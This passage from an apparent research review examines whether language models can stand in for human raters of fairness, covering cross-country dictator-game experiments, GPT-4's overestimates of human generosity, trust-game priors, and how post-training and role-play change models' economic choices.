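This measure is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for $4.50 and $1.50, and 0 for an even split. With two people it equals the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the 2025 version, gives averages of 0.366 when the winner was lucky, 0.417 when the winner was lucky and redistribution was wasteful, and 0.678 when the winner had worked better. The effect of merit is therefore 0.31. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues' 2020 draft slides for *Fairness Across the World* give a somewhat smaller effect, 0.26. Both figures are at least five times the effect of wasteful redistribution.

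The choices also show how common the three views of fairness from Cappelen and colleagues' 2007 investment experiment are in each country. Egalitarians want an equal split whatever caused the inequality. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from better work but not from luck. Libertarians accept inequality from either source. Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers worked out the share holding each view by comparing groups, as Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attitudes to inequality*.

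Suppose 30% of a country's spectators split the money equally when the winner had worked better, and 40% left some inequality when the winner was lucky. The country then has 30% egalitarians and 40% libertarians, and the remaining 30% are meritocrats. The calculation assumes that nobody both accepts inequality from luck and rejects inequality from better work, since such a person would count as both a libertarian and an egalitarian.

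Meritocrats are more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person. They are rare in China and India. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published study, most people in those two countries opposed redistributing money won by chance.

Countries don't fall into a single order from most to least egalitarian. The table below uses the 2020 slides to rank six of the 60 countries, where 1 means spectators left the least inequality.

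| Country | Rank when the winner was lucky | Rank when the winner worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 |
| United States | 28 | 57 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 |
| India | 58 | 36 |
| China | 60 | 58 |

Small differences in rank mean little, because only about 330 people in a typical country saw each version. But the changes in rank for Canada and Bangladesh are much too large to dismiss for that reason. Of all 60 countries, Canada showed the largest effect of merit and India the smallest. Canadians look egalitarian when they share out lottery winnings, but they accept much more inequality when the money is earned.

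The United States also shows that generosity and a preference for equality are different things. It belongs to the most altruistic region in the Global Preference Survey, yet its people accept more inequality than most when the richer worker has earned the money. Someone can donate to charity and also believe, without contradiction, that the better worker should keep her pay.

### A large gap between two countries

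A simulated rater should account for nationality, even though most variation in fairness preferences is within countries. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which Cappelen, Falch, Huang and Tungodden asked over 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai to make decisions about pairs of children who had done the same task. Only one child in each pair had received money, and the adult could redistribute it. Norwegians were far more inclined than people in Shanghai to make the children's earnings equal.

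A gap between two countries can be large even when most of the variation is within them. In an invented example, 60% of people in one country choose equality, compared with 20% in another. If both countries count equally, 40% of people choose equality overall, and the total variance of this yes-or-no choice is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each country is 20 percentage points from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.2² = 0.04, only about 17% of the total.

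But a forecast that was right for the first country would be wrong by 40 percentage points in the second, far more than GPT-4's average error on dictator games. Variation between individuals matters when predicting one person's choice, but most of it cancels out in a population's average, while the difference between countries remains.

A reward model trained on pooled judgements from both countries can also contradict the majority view in one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% support gives equality a reward advantage of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in the first country. In the second, equality has a disadvantage of about 1.4. If a developer pools equal numbers of judgements from each, equality ends up with a disadvantage of about 0.4, so the reward model gives inequality a higher reward for everybody, even though most people in the first country prefer equality. This would happen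 even with honest human raters. Simulated raters would at best have the same problem, unless the developer asks for separate ratings for each country and keeps them apart.

### Whether language models reproduce the differences

Atari and colleagues argued in *Which Humans?* (2023) that ChatGPT's answers to psychological questions most resemble those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. The models they tested are now old, and even if a model answers surveys like a Westerner, we can't infer how it will divide money.

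González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tested this more directly with GPT-3.5. They used web searches to write a profile of each of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Machiguenga. They then had the model role-play a typical member of each society in the dictator and ultimatum games. The model answered yes or no to each possible split, in steps of 10%, and the researchers repeated every game 100 times.

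The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, whose real counterparts cooperate mainly within the family, were more selfish than the simulated Aché, who have strong norms of sharing food. None of the six simulated groups was purely selfish. The researchers report similar results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were stronger models at the time.

The researchers describe the match with human data as qualitative and don't give an error for each society. Only three of the six societies had human data for the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the simulated players rejected more offers than real people had. The researchers suggest that the societies may have become more integrated into markets since the original experiments. This is possible, but the same explanation could explain away almost any mismatch.

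It is also unclear what the test shows, because a profile that describes a people as sharing their catch equally already contains much of the answer. A model might turn such a description into generous choices without having any information on how generous those people are. Many of the web pages behind the profiles were also by Western writers. The 100 repetitions don't solve these problems, because they measure how much one simulated person's answers vary, not how much the members of a society differ. González Bonorino and colleagues propose running the simulation for a society that nobody has studied and then doing the experiment there, which would be a better test.

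Without a profile, ChatGPT was consistently prosocial, and somewhat more so than people in WEIRD countries usually are. The model's default is therefore not simply a copy of Western behaviour, so a developer can't assume it is reliable even in the West.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared choices about risk by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with survey answers from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers ran the models in both English and Chinese. Both models were further from the real answers in Chinese, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Prompting in the local language is an obvious way to make a model more representative, but it made these models less so. This result concerns risk and may not hold for fairness.

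Models also seem to miss much of the variation within countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between chatbot answers that expressed different values. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but many preferred answers well away from it, in every direction. Repeated answers drawn from language models covered traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and "survival" values, which put security ahead of self-expression, 30% of the time. A simulated rater built on such a model could get a country's average about right but fail to reflect the views of a large minority.

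The 60-country experiment would allow a much better test of fairness forecasts. Researchers could have a model predict how spectators in each country divided the money in the luck and merit versions, then report the error for each country in each version. They would need to account for the possibility that the model saw the results in training, because the slides have been public since 2020 and the working paper since March 2025. A recent model might correctly place Norway and China at opposite ends of the ranking from its training data without being able to predict anything new about either country.

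### One correction for two countries

Capraro and colleagues' dictator games come from 12 countries, so an average error across them could hide different errors in each. Suppose that a model forecasts giving of 42% wherever the game takes place. In country A people in fact give 25%, and in country B they give 45%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | True giving | Forecast | Error | Corrected forecast | Remaining error |
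|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 25% | 42% | +17 | 35% | +10 |
| Country B | 45% | 42% | −3 | 35% | −10 |
| Average | 35% | 42% | +7 | 35% | 0 |

The model's forecasts are seven points too high on average. If a developer subtracts seven points from every forecast, the average becomes correct, but the forecast for country B goes from three points too low to ten points too low.

No other single correction solves this. Subtracting any number moves both errors by the same amount, so they stay 20 points apart, which is the true gap between the countries. At least one error is therefore ten points or more in one direction or the other.

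A model that responded to the country's name could do better. Suppose it forecast 38% for country A and 46% for country B, which is the right order but less than half the actual gap. Subtracting seven points from each forecast would then leave A's six points too high and B's six points too low. The developer could reduce these errors further by widening the gap between the forecasts, but would need human data from a good number of countries to know how much to widen it.

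Even a separate correction for each country may not work for other kinds of decisions. A developer who corrected a model using only decisions about lottery winnings would learn that Canadians and Norwegians oppose inequality almost equally, and would then expect them to agree about earned money too.

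## Experiments that ask a model to forecast dictator-game choices

A developer who wanted to correct GPT-4's forecast of 42.4% would need to know whether the excess is about the same in every game, and whether it comes from the model or from the way researchers processed its answers. Capraro and colleagues give enough detail in their preprint of February 2024 to go a long way with both questions, because an appendix lists the forecast and the observed average game by game. (*Scientific Reports* published a version of the study in 2025.)

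### How the test worked

Capraro and colleagues wanted to give GPT-4 the same instructions that human dictators had read. To collect these, they searched the literature and asked behavioural scientists on two professional forums and at conferences. They accepted unpublished work so that the collection would not favour striking results. They found 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles, covering experiments in 12 countries. Of these, 94 were for standard dictator games, eight were for games in which the dictator could also take money from the recipient, and six were for games in which the dictator had to transfer either nothing or everything.

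The researchers pasted each set into GPT-4 and asked for the choices of 1,000 people in the country concerned, in the form X±Y, with Y as the error. They deleted the chat after each game so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

GPT-4 often answered in broad groups, such as people who give something but less than half. Capraro and colleagues converted every answer into the share of people giving 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, dividing each group evenly among the steps it covered. In 11 of the 108 cases the groups didn't fit the steps, usually because the endowment was an awkward sum like 16 euros. They asked GPT-4 to redo one such answer in 10% steps, but its numbers didn't add up to 1,000 even after several attempts, so they did the arithmetic themselves.

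The researchers also tried Bard and Bing, the chatbots that Google and Microsoft offered at the time, but dropped both. Bard confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game and gave totals far from 1,000 while stating that they were correct. Bing mostly declined to guess. The study's results therefore cover only GPT-4.

### Too many people who give everything

GPT-4's forecast was too high in 74 of the 94 standard games. For 41 of them, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the forecast with the full range of gifts people made. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other three rows.

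| Size of gift | Forecast | Observed | Effect on the forecast mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% | None |
| Exactly half | 15.7% | 25.9% | −5.1 points |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% | +13.1 points |
| Any other amount | 40.4% | 30.9% | Perhaps +3 points |

Someone who gives everything contributes 100% to the average, so overestimating the share of such people by 13.1 percentage points raises the forecast average by 13.1 points, more than the entire 12-point gap. Underestimating the share who give half by 10.2 percentage points lowers it by half that, or 5.1 points. If other gifts average 30% of the endowment in both columns, overestimating the share of people who make them adds about 3 points, bringing the net effect to about 11 points.

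GPT-4 predicted that two and a half times as many people would give away all their money as actually did, but it underestimated how many would share it equally. Its error was therefore more than a slight overestimate of everyone's kindness. In the Fehr–Schmidt model nobody gives more than half, so no values of alpha and beta could reproduce this forecast.

### The error in individual games

A paper by Kuang and Bicchieri supplies 16 of the 94 standard games and accounts for a good part of the bias. They ran a control condition in the United States and 15 other conditions, whose labels refer to injunctions and social norms with words such as "should", "appropriate" and "approved". Across the 16 games, GPT-4 forecast that people would give 60% on average, but they gave 31%. In the seven conditions labelled as social norms, the forecasts average 72%, but people gave 27%, slightly less than the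 29% in the control condition. The moral wording seems to have raised GPT-4's forecasts a great deal, but it had almost no effect on what people gave. Without these 16 games, GPT-4's average overstatement of giving falls from about 12 percentage points to between 8 and 9.

GPT-4 made other large errors. In a Spanish experiment, students divided extra points in their final economics grade. They gave away 12% of the points in the baseline version, but GPT-4 forecast 52.5%. It underestimated giving in an American game, forecasting 17.5% when people gave 59.6%.

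GPT-4 did not predict which standard games would produce more giving. Across the games listed in the appendix, the correlation between forecast and observed giving is about −0.03, and leaving out Kuang and Bicchieri's games doesn't improve it. Capraro and colleagues don't report this check, but the appendix makes it possible.

The typical size of GPT-4's error (the root mean square, which weighs large misses more heavily) was about 20 points. Subtracting the average excess from every forecast would correct GPT-4's average and reduce the typical error to about 16 points. Forecasting 31% every time, regardless of the instructions, would have given an error of only about 9 points.

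This comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4. Capraro and colleagues appear to have recorded one reply for each standard game, and averaging ten replies would remove most of the randomness in a single one. The human averages are also noisy, but only a lot of noise could hide a strong relationship across more than 90 games.

GPT-4 still overestimated average giving in the researchers' own checks. They repeated the analysis with the 69 standard games that were online before 2021, because GPT-4 might have done better on experiments whose results it could have read in training. It forecast giving of 39.9%, but people actually gave 29.2%. For the 60 games in English-speaking countries, it forecast 42.9% and people gave 30.7%.

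They also tested whether the error depended on the length of the instructions, the number of citations, the use of students, the year, the language of the country or the dictator's starting share of the money. None of these had a statistically significant effect. The dictator's starting share came closest to significance, with larger overstatements where dictators started with less of the total. This pattern may only reflect the games with an option to take, where the recipient starts with money and GPT-4 made larger errors. The reported p-value for the starting share is 0.054, but the reported t-statistic would normally mean a p-value of about 0.01, so one of them is probably a misprint.

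### Could the conversion have created the bias?

Dividing GPT-4's broad groups evenly among 10% steps adds information that was not in its answers. The sample reply that Capraro and colleagues print in full shows how much this matters. The dictator has ten one-dollar bills, and GPT-4's estimates for 1,000 Americans were as follows.

| Choice | People | Average gift after even division |
|---|---|---|
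| Keep everything | 200 ± 50 | 0% |
| Leave some, but less than half | 300 ± 50 | 25% |
| Split equally | 350 ± 50 | 50% |
| Leave more than half | 100 ± 50 | 75% |
| Leave everything | 50 ± 30 | 100% |

The mean is

$$0.30 \times 25 + 0.35 \times 50 + 0.10 \times 75 + 0.05 \times 100 = 37.5\%$$

If the 300 people in the second group had all left one dollar, instead of spreading evenly between one and four, the mean would be 4.5 points lower. If the 100 who left more than half had all left six dollars, it would fall by another 1.5 points. Dividing each group evenly could therefore have raised or lowered this forecast by at most six points.

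Capraro and colleagues work through only one awkward case, and it suggests a smaller effect. For a Finnish game with 16 euros, GPT-4's groups imply a mean of 30.0% if people spread evenly over whole euros, while the converted table has a mean of 31.4%. When the researchers dropped all such cases, the overall gap grew slightly, to 43.5% against 30.5%.

The even division can't explain the surplus of people who give everything, because the printed replies listed them as a separate group. For a game with a ten-cent endowment, GPT-4 predicted that 300 out of 1,000 people would give it all away.

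The preprint's list of frequencies for the ten-dollar reply leaves out the equal split, which was GPT-4's largest group. The appendix also gives the forecast for the same study as 43.2%, not 37.5%, which may be a recording error or come from a different reply. Both figures are below the 44.9% that people gave, so the paper's main example is one of the minority of cases in which GPT-4 was not too optimistic.

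The ten-cent reply doesn't match the appendix either. If the 100 people whom GPT-4 left in a mixed group gave half on average, the reply implies a mean of about 52%, but the appendix lists 38.8% for that study. GPT-4's answers to the same instructions may therefore vary by more than ten percentage points between attempts. This variation mostly averages out over 94 games, so the estimate of a 12-point bias is fairly reliable, but the estimated error for any one game is not.

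### The stated margins

Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a margin of error on every estimate but never analysed those margins. In the replies they published, the margins range from 2 to 5 percentage points. If those margins are typical, they are much too narrow, because GPT-4 on average underestimated the share of people who give nothing by 12 percentage points and overestimated the share who give everything by 13.

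The margins in the ten-dollar reply also imply a margin for average giving. If the errors in the groups are independent, it is

$$\sqrt{(0.25 \times 5)^2 + (0.5 \times 5)^2 + (0.75 \times 5)^2 + (1 \times 3)^2} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

The typical error across the standard games was about 20 points, more than three times the figure of 5.6. The prompt didn't define "error", but 5.6 is too low under any ordinary meaning of the word.

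The margins are roughly wide enough to allow for sampling error and little else. If exactly 20% of a large population would keep everything, a random sample of 1,000 would nearly always contain between 175 and 225 such people. GPT-4's margin of 50 easily covers that variation, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the 20% figure is itself wrong, which was by far the larger risk in these games.

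### Taking, boosting and stealing

GPT-4 did better at predicting the direction of changes in people's behaviour. When dictators could also take money, it forecast that the share giving anything would fall from 77.4% to 55.5%, and the share giving half from 23.6% to 8.5%. Both shares do fall in experiments, but the forecast fall in givers was too small, judging by List's experiment, where the option to take one dollar halved the share who gave.

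The forecast of average giving in these games also had the wrong sign. GPT-4 forecast that dictators would give 17.6% on average, but they took 16.7%. This 34-point gap looks about three times as large as the one in the standard game, though the scale is wider. In List's five-dollar version, dictators can choose anything from taking 100% to giving 100%. GPT-4 forecast that they would give 32% in that version, but they took 49.6%.

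The six all-or-nothing games came from one American experiment by Capraro and Vanzo. The sums at stake were the same in every game, and only the verb describing the choice changed. In one game, for example, people chose whether to "boost" the recipient, and in another whether to "steal" from the recipient. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each version eight times and averaged the replies. The table gives the share of people who chose the altruistic option.

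| Verb | Forecast | Observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 36.8% | 5.0% | 31.8 |
| Give | 32.5% | 8.5% | 24.0 |
| Donate | 33.8% | 11.5% | 22.3 |
| Demand | 37.5% | 14.5% | 23.0 |
| Take | 40.0% | 15.5% | 24.5 |
| Steal | 55.0% | 29.5% | 25.5 |

Capraro and colleagues credit GPT-4 with predicting that "steal" would make people the most altruistic, and fault it for not predicting how selfish "boost" would make them. This somewhat understates the forecasts' accuracy. GPT-4 ranked the five verbs other than "boost" in the right order, and its forecasts for them were all 22 to 26 points too high. Subtracting 24 points from each would bring all five within 2 points of the actual results.

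So an error that looked hopelessly irregular in the standard games was nearly constant here. Averaging eight replies probably helped. It also helps that these six games differ in a single word, while the standard games differ in their countries, sums, recipients and procedures all at once. (The experiment dates from 2019, so GPT-4 might have read about it, although a model that remembered the results should not have been 24 points too high.)

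### Expectations about cooperation

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden 'rationality' of cooperation*, found similar optimism in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Both players do well if they cooperate, but the second player earns most by betraying a first player who has cooperated.

In *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research*, Bauer explains that the researchers had GPT play against a person and also asked it, as first player, how likely the person was to cooperate after each of its possible moves. This is close to forecasting a dictator's choice, because the second player already knows the first player's move. The second player's choice therefore reflects how much they care about the other player's money, and any wish to repay a kindness or punish a betrayal.

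GPT overestimated how often people would cooperate. According to SAFE, the Frankfurt research institute that ran the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also forecast more cooperation than the human players expected from each other. As the second player, GPT-4 itself cooperated far more often than people did. It cooperated 93% of the time after the first player cooperated and 68.5% of the time after a betrayal, compared with 47% and 16% for people.

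*Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025) reports the same two results for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. It also reports that the model's choices fit a formal model of concern for fairness and efficiency that describes most people in similar settings. GPT-4 Turbo might therefore represent roughly the right motives but get their strength wrong, which would be easier to correct than having the wrong motives.

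These results make it less likely that the optimism is specific to the dictator game. They are only weak evidence that it is common among language models, because all the models came from OpenAI and belong to the generation that Capraro and colleagues tested.

### Newer models and the trust game

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Capraro and colleagues' forecasts with a frontier model released that year. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, having asked 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026 how people behave in the trust game.

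In that game, one player sends some of her ten dollars to another, and the experimenter triples the amount. The recipient then decides how much to return. If she sends five dollars, he receives fifteen, and if he returns six, his return ratio is 6/15, or 40%. The average ratio was 37.2% in a meta-analysis of human experiments.

Yan and colleagues used iterated learning, rather than asking for a number directly, to measure the expectation a model brings to the game before it sees any data. The model sees what five pairs of players did and predicts what fraction the next recipient will return. A computer then generates five new pairs in which recipients return that fraction on average, shows them to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeats this 30 times. They ran 270 of these chains for each model, with starting values from 10% to 90%. Because each prompt contains only five pairs, the starting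 value soon stops affecting the predictions, which come to reflect the model's own expectation.

The theory behind this assumes that the model combines its expectation with the data as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose its prior expectation about the return ratio is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. The five recipients get 75 dollars between them. If they return $Y$ dollars, the model's updated average is

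$$\hat{r} = \frac{a + Y}{a + b + 75}$$

In the next round recipients return $75\hat{r}$ dollars on average. In the long run the average prediction $m$ must therefore reproduce itself, so that

$$m = \frac{a + 75m}{a + b + 75}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad m = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The chain settles around the prior mean. The standard proof that it recovers the whole prior distribution requires the model to answer with a random draw from its updated beliefs. If the model reported its best estimate instead, the mean would still be right but the spread would be wrong, so the mean is the safer result to rely on.

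The forecasts varied by model, and GPT-4.1's were the closest to the human data. The forecasts from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, among the newest models tested, predicted that people would return less than they do. A model's general ability, measured by how often people prefer its answers, was not significantly related to how closely its forecasts matched the human data.

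This is good evidence that not every language model is too optimistic about people, but weaker evidence that newer models have overcome the bias in the dictator game. Returning money to somebody who has trusted you is different from giving it to a stranger who has done nothing, and a model could underestimate how much people return while overestimating how much they give. The models also saw five examples each time, while GPT-4 had only the instructions. And GPT-5.2's forecast was too pessimistic, so subtracting a few points to correct for optimism would have made it worse.

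Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the first player. GPT-4.1 predicted that recipients would return about 18% to a first player who was neither warm nor competent, 35% to one who was warm but not competent, and 45% to one who was both. The researchers had no human data for these descriptions, so it is unclear whether people respond as strongly. One reason to doubt that they do is that GPT-4 exaggerated the effect of moral wording in Kuang and Bicchieri's games.

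### Where the optimism might come from

Capraro and colleagues suggest two causes without testing either. GPT-4 may have learned a flattering view of people from its training text, or from RLHF, when raters rewarded answers that sounded agreeable. In The Next Web's *A prisoner’s dilemma shows AI’s path to human cooperation* (2023), Bauer similarly names initial training, data selection and human feedback as possible sources of GPT's humanlike traits.

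It is hard to believe that GPT-4 only reproduced what economists have written about the dictator game, because it would then have forecast less giving. Engel's average of about 28% was available years before GPT-4, and Bing found and quoted it while failing at the same task. The training-text explanation must therefore rely on other kinds of text, such as the many descriptions of how one ought to treat a stranger.

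The RLHF explanation would be easy to test directly. Some developers publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to be a helpful assistant. A researcher could give both the same dictator-game instructions and see whether the second predicts more giving. No one seems to have done this, but two large studies from 2026 compare such pairs on other tasks.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its assistant version. It correlated the probability each model gave to a player's possible choices with what people chose. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but in one-shot games the assistant version predicted them better in 57 of 71 pairs.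 The assistant version also predicted first-round choices better in three of the repeated games.

Their explanation is that further training shifts a model from what people do towards what people approve of, which improves its forecasts where the two coincide but worsens them once players start to bluff and retaliate. This does not clearly support the RLHF explanation of GPT-4's optimism, because the dictator game is one-shot, and in one-shot games their results favour the assistant versions. The correlation they used also can't detect a constant bias, such as overstating every probability by twelve points.

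"Normative" here can mean either the Nash equilibrium, which is the textbook solution for self-interested players, or what raters approve of. Shapira and colleagues found that the assistant versions were closer to the Nash equilibrium in one-shot games, but their study did not include the dictator game. The equilibrium in that game is to keep everything, so a shift towards it would make forecasts less generous, whereas a shift towards what raters approve of would make them more generous.

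Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a measure that does detect constant errors: the probability a model gives to the responses people actually made. Their data cover more than 200,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Assistant versions predicted people's responses less well than base models did in nearly every comparison, and the gap grew from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next. The effects were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation. Binz and colleagues give no separate result for giving money, and a worse fit could come from predicting either too little or too much generosity.

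So later training does change how models predict people, which keeps the RLHF explanation alive. The shape of GPT-4's error counts somewhat against it. Shapira and colleagues describe the effect of such training with a formula in which each possible output $x$ becomes more or less likely according to its reward $r(x)$:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability and $\tau$ controls how strongly the reward counts. If GPT-4 had started from the observed shares of people and training had tilted them in this way to produce the forecast shares, the odds of giving everything rather than nothing would have risen about fourfold. The odds of giving half rather than nothing would have stayed almost the same or fallen slightly. Raters who like fairness should have raised both. This is only a rough analogy, because raters reward whole replies rather than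 the people imagined in them, but a simple preference for nice behaviour doesn't predict this pattern.

GPT-4 may have had little idea what people would do and spread them across the obvious answers, a more mundane possibility that Capraro and colleagues don't discuss. Dividing 1,000 people equally among giving nothing, less than half, half, more than half and everything would put 20% in each group. GPT-4's average forecast was close to that, with 22% giving nothing, 16% half, 22% everything and 40% the rest. An equal split implies an average gift of 50%, so guessing this way looks like optimism whenever people give less than half, as they did in nearly all of these games. The forecasts for the all-or-nothing games are also pulled towards 50%, and a player who guessed 50% in Bauer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma would also have been too optimistic.

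Guessing can't fully explain GPT-4's forecasts. In List's five-dollar version of the taking game, guesses spread evenly over the options would average zero, but GPT-4 forecast that people would give 32%. In Kuang and Bicchieri's social-norm conditions, its forecasts were mostly above 70%, well past the middle of the scale. GPT-4 does seem to have overestimated generosity in these cases, especially when the instructions mentioned what others approve of. In the ordinary games, guessing would produce much the same forecasts as overestimating generosity, and the two problems need different remedies. Human data on a few games might be enough to measure a consistent overestimate and subtract it, but if the model is guessing, its forecasts contain no information about the next game that a correction could recover.

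## Experiments in which the model plays the dictator

Many researchers ask the model to play the dictator instead of asking it to forecast what people would do. A model can split the money evenly and still correctly forecast that most people wouldn't, so an unusual choice doesn't necessarily mean that its forecasts are wrong.

Whether a choice counts as an error depends on the instructions. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a human would, giving much more or less than people do is an error. If the model plays as itself, there is no right answer, because it has no use for the ten dollars and hasn't been told to behave like a person.

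Role-play resembles simulated rating in one way, because a developer who uses a model as a rater also asks it to choose many times and treats the choices as if a crowd of people had made them. So it matters whether the choices lean towards generosity, whether they vary as much as people's do, and whether rewording the question changes them.

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, set both tasks to ten models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1. In the role-play trials, each model took on a random persona, with an age, income, occupation and personality type, and divided a sum of $10 to $100. In the prediction trials, it estimated what such a person would do. Ma then checked whether giving rose and fell with the same factors as in human studies. People give more, for instance, to somebody they will meet afterwards. GPT-4o matched the human direction on two factors when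 it played and four when it predicted, while the largest Llama matched ten in both tasks. (The maximum was 12, because human studies offer no clear direction for two of the 14 factors.)

Results on the two tasks were similar enough that role-play seems to be some guide to forecasting, at least for which circumstances raise or lower giving. But the check doesn't measure how much a model gives, so a model could match all 12 factors and still give far too much.

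### Usually more generous than people, but not always

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from eight companies to divide ten dollars with another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each one ten times. They then repeated this with other sums, other units and other system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message).

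Most of the models typically split the money evenly, whatever the setting. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they often gave away more than half. Only Qwen leaned noticeably towards keeping the money. The models played as themselves, and in most settings they had been instructed to be a helpful assistant, so these results are better evidence that the models are generous by default than that they are wrong about people.

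Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, told ten models to respond as if they were human. They adapted the instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Each model made 150 choices in every condition. The table averages the results over the four original stakes.

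| Player | Gave as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| People | no data | 19% |

(The paper's own list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so those two labels may be wrong.)

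Five of the ten models gave more than the 28% that Engel found for people, and five gave less. But Engel's figure is probably too high a benchmark here, because the instructions say that a proposer who wants to leave with as much money as possible should offer the minimum. Andersen and colleagues chose such language to encourage low offers, and their participants offered only 19% in a game where people usually offer around 40%. Nobody has run the dictator version of that game with people. If people would give no more than 19% to a recipient who can't refuse, at least six of the ten models were too generous.

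People usually offer more when the other player can refuse, but half of the models in the table gave more when the other player couldn't. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning. But the models may have been following advice in their instructions. The ultimatum instructions contain a much longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator instructions do, with the explanation that a money-minded responder would accept it.

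A single model can err in both directions. As dictator, GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of a 20-rupee stake, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of 200,000 rupees, a stake the researchers added. People's ultimatum offers in the Indian experiment fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 24% to 12%.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose splits in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for the smallest Llama, with Mistral 7B at 62%. Offers above half are hard to explain as strategy, because a responder has little reason to reject an even split. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback makes some models too polite, but they didn't test this.

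Their most useful result for simulated raters comes from comparing prompts in which the model played for itself with prompts in which it advised a person. With $10 at stake, their estimates for the larger Llama are as follows.

| | Other player is an AI | Other player is a person |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays for itself | about 100% | 80% |
| The model advises a person | 10% | 25% |

A model that gives away everything when it plays for itself can therefore recommend a fairly stingy offer to a user. Like an adviser, a rater comparing two pieces of advice has no money at stake, so the top row could be a poor guide to how this model would rate them. Not all the models behaved this way, and Mistral was slightly more generous as an adviser.

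Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) is the broadest test of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It compares twelve of them with published human averages. In the dictator game, none of the twelve had an average reliably within five percentage points of the human average of 28%. The test doesn't show whether they gave more or less than people do. In the ultimatum game, eight models offered clearly more than the human average of 40%, three offered about half as much as people do, and one matched the human average. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

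*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 comparisons of models with people and calls the direction of the differences strikingly consistent, with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. The direction is less consistent than that suggests, because the Nash equilibrium in the dictator game is to give nothing, which is the least fair split. Models do seem to err more often by being too generous, but a developer who corrected every model for this would make DeepSeek-R1 and Opus worse.

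### Less variety than people

The models Ma tested mostly gave either nothing or exactly half. These are popular choices among people too, but a large minority of human dictators give some other amount. Assigning random personas did not make the models' choices as varied as people's, and the amount GPT-4o gave was unrelated to nearly all of the traits Ma assigned to it.

Some models' choices hardly vary. In Polachek and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 of its dictator choices at 20 rupees, and exactly 20% every time at 2,000 rupees. The paper's standard errors imply that individual people's ultimatum offers typically differed from the average by 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on the stake, while GPT-4's dictator choices differed by about 2 to 7.

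GPT-5.1 is an exception, with a typical difference of 12 to 24 points, at least as wide as the range for people. This doesn't necessarily mean that its responses vary the way people's do. The figures combine trials in which the model began with no money and trials in which it began with 493 rupees, so some of the variation may come from the prompts.

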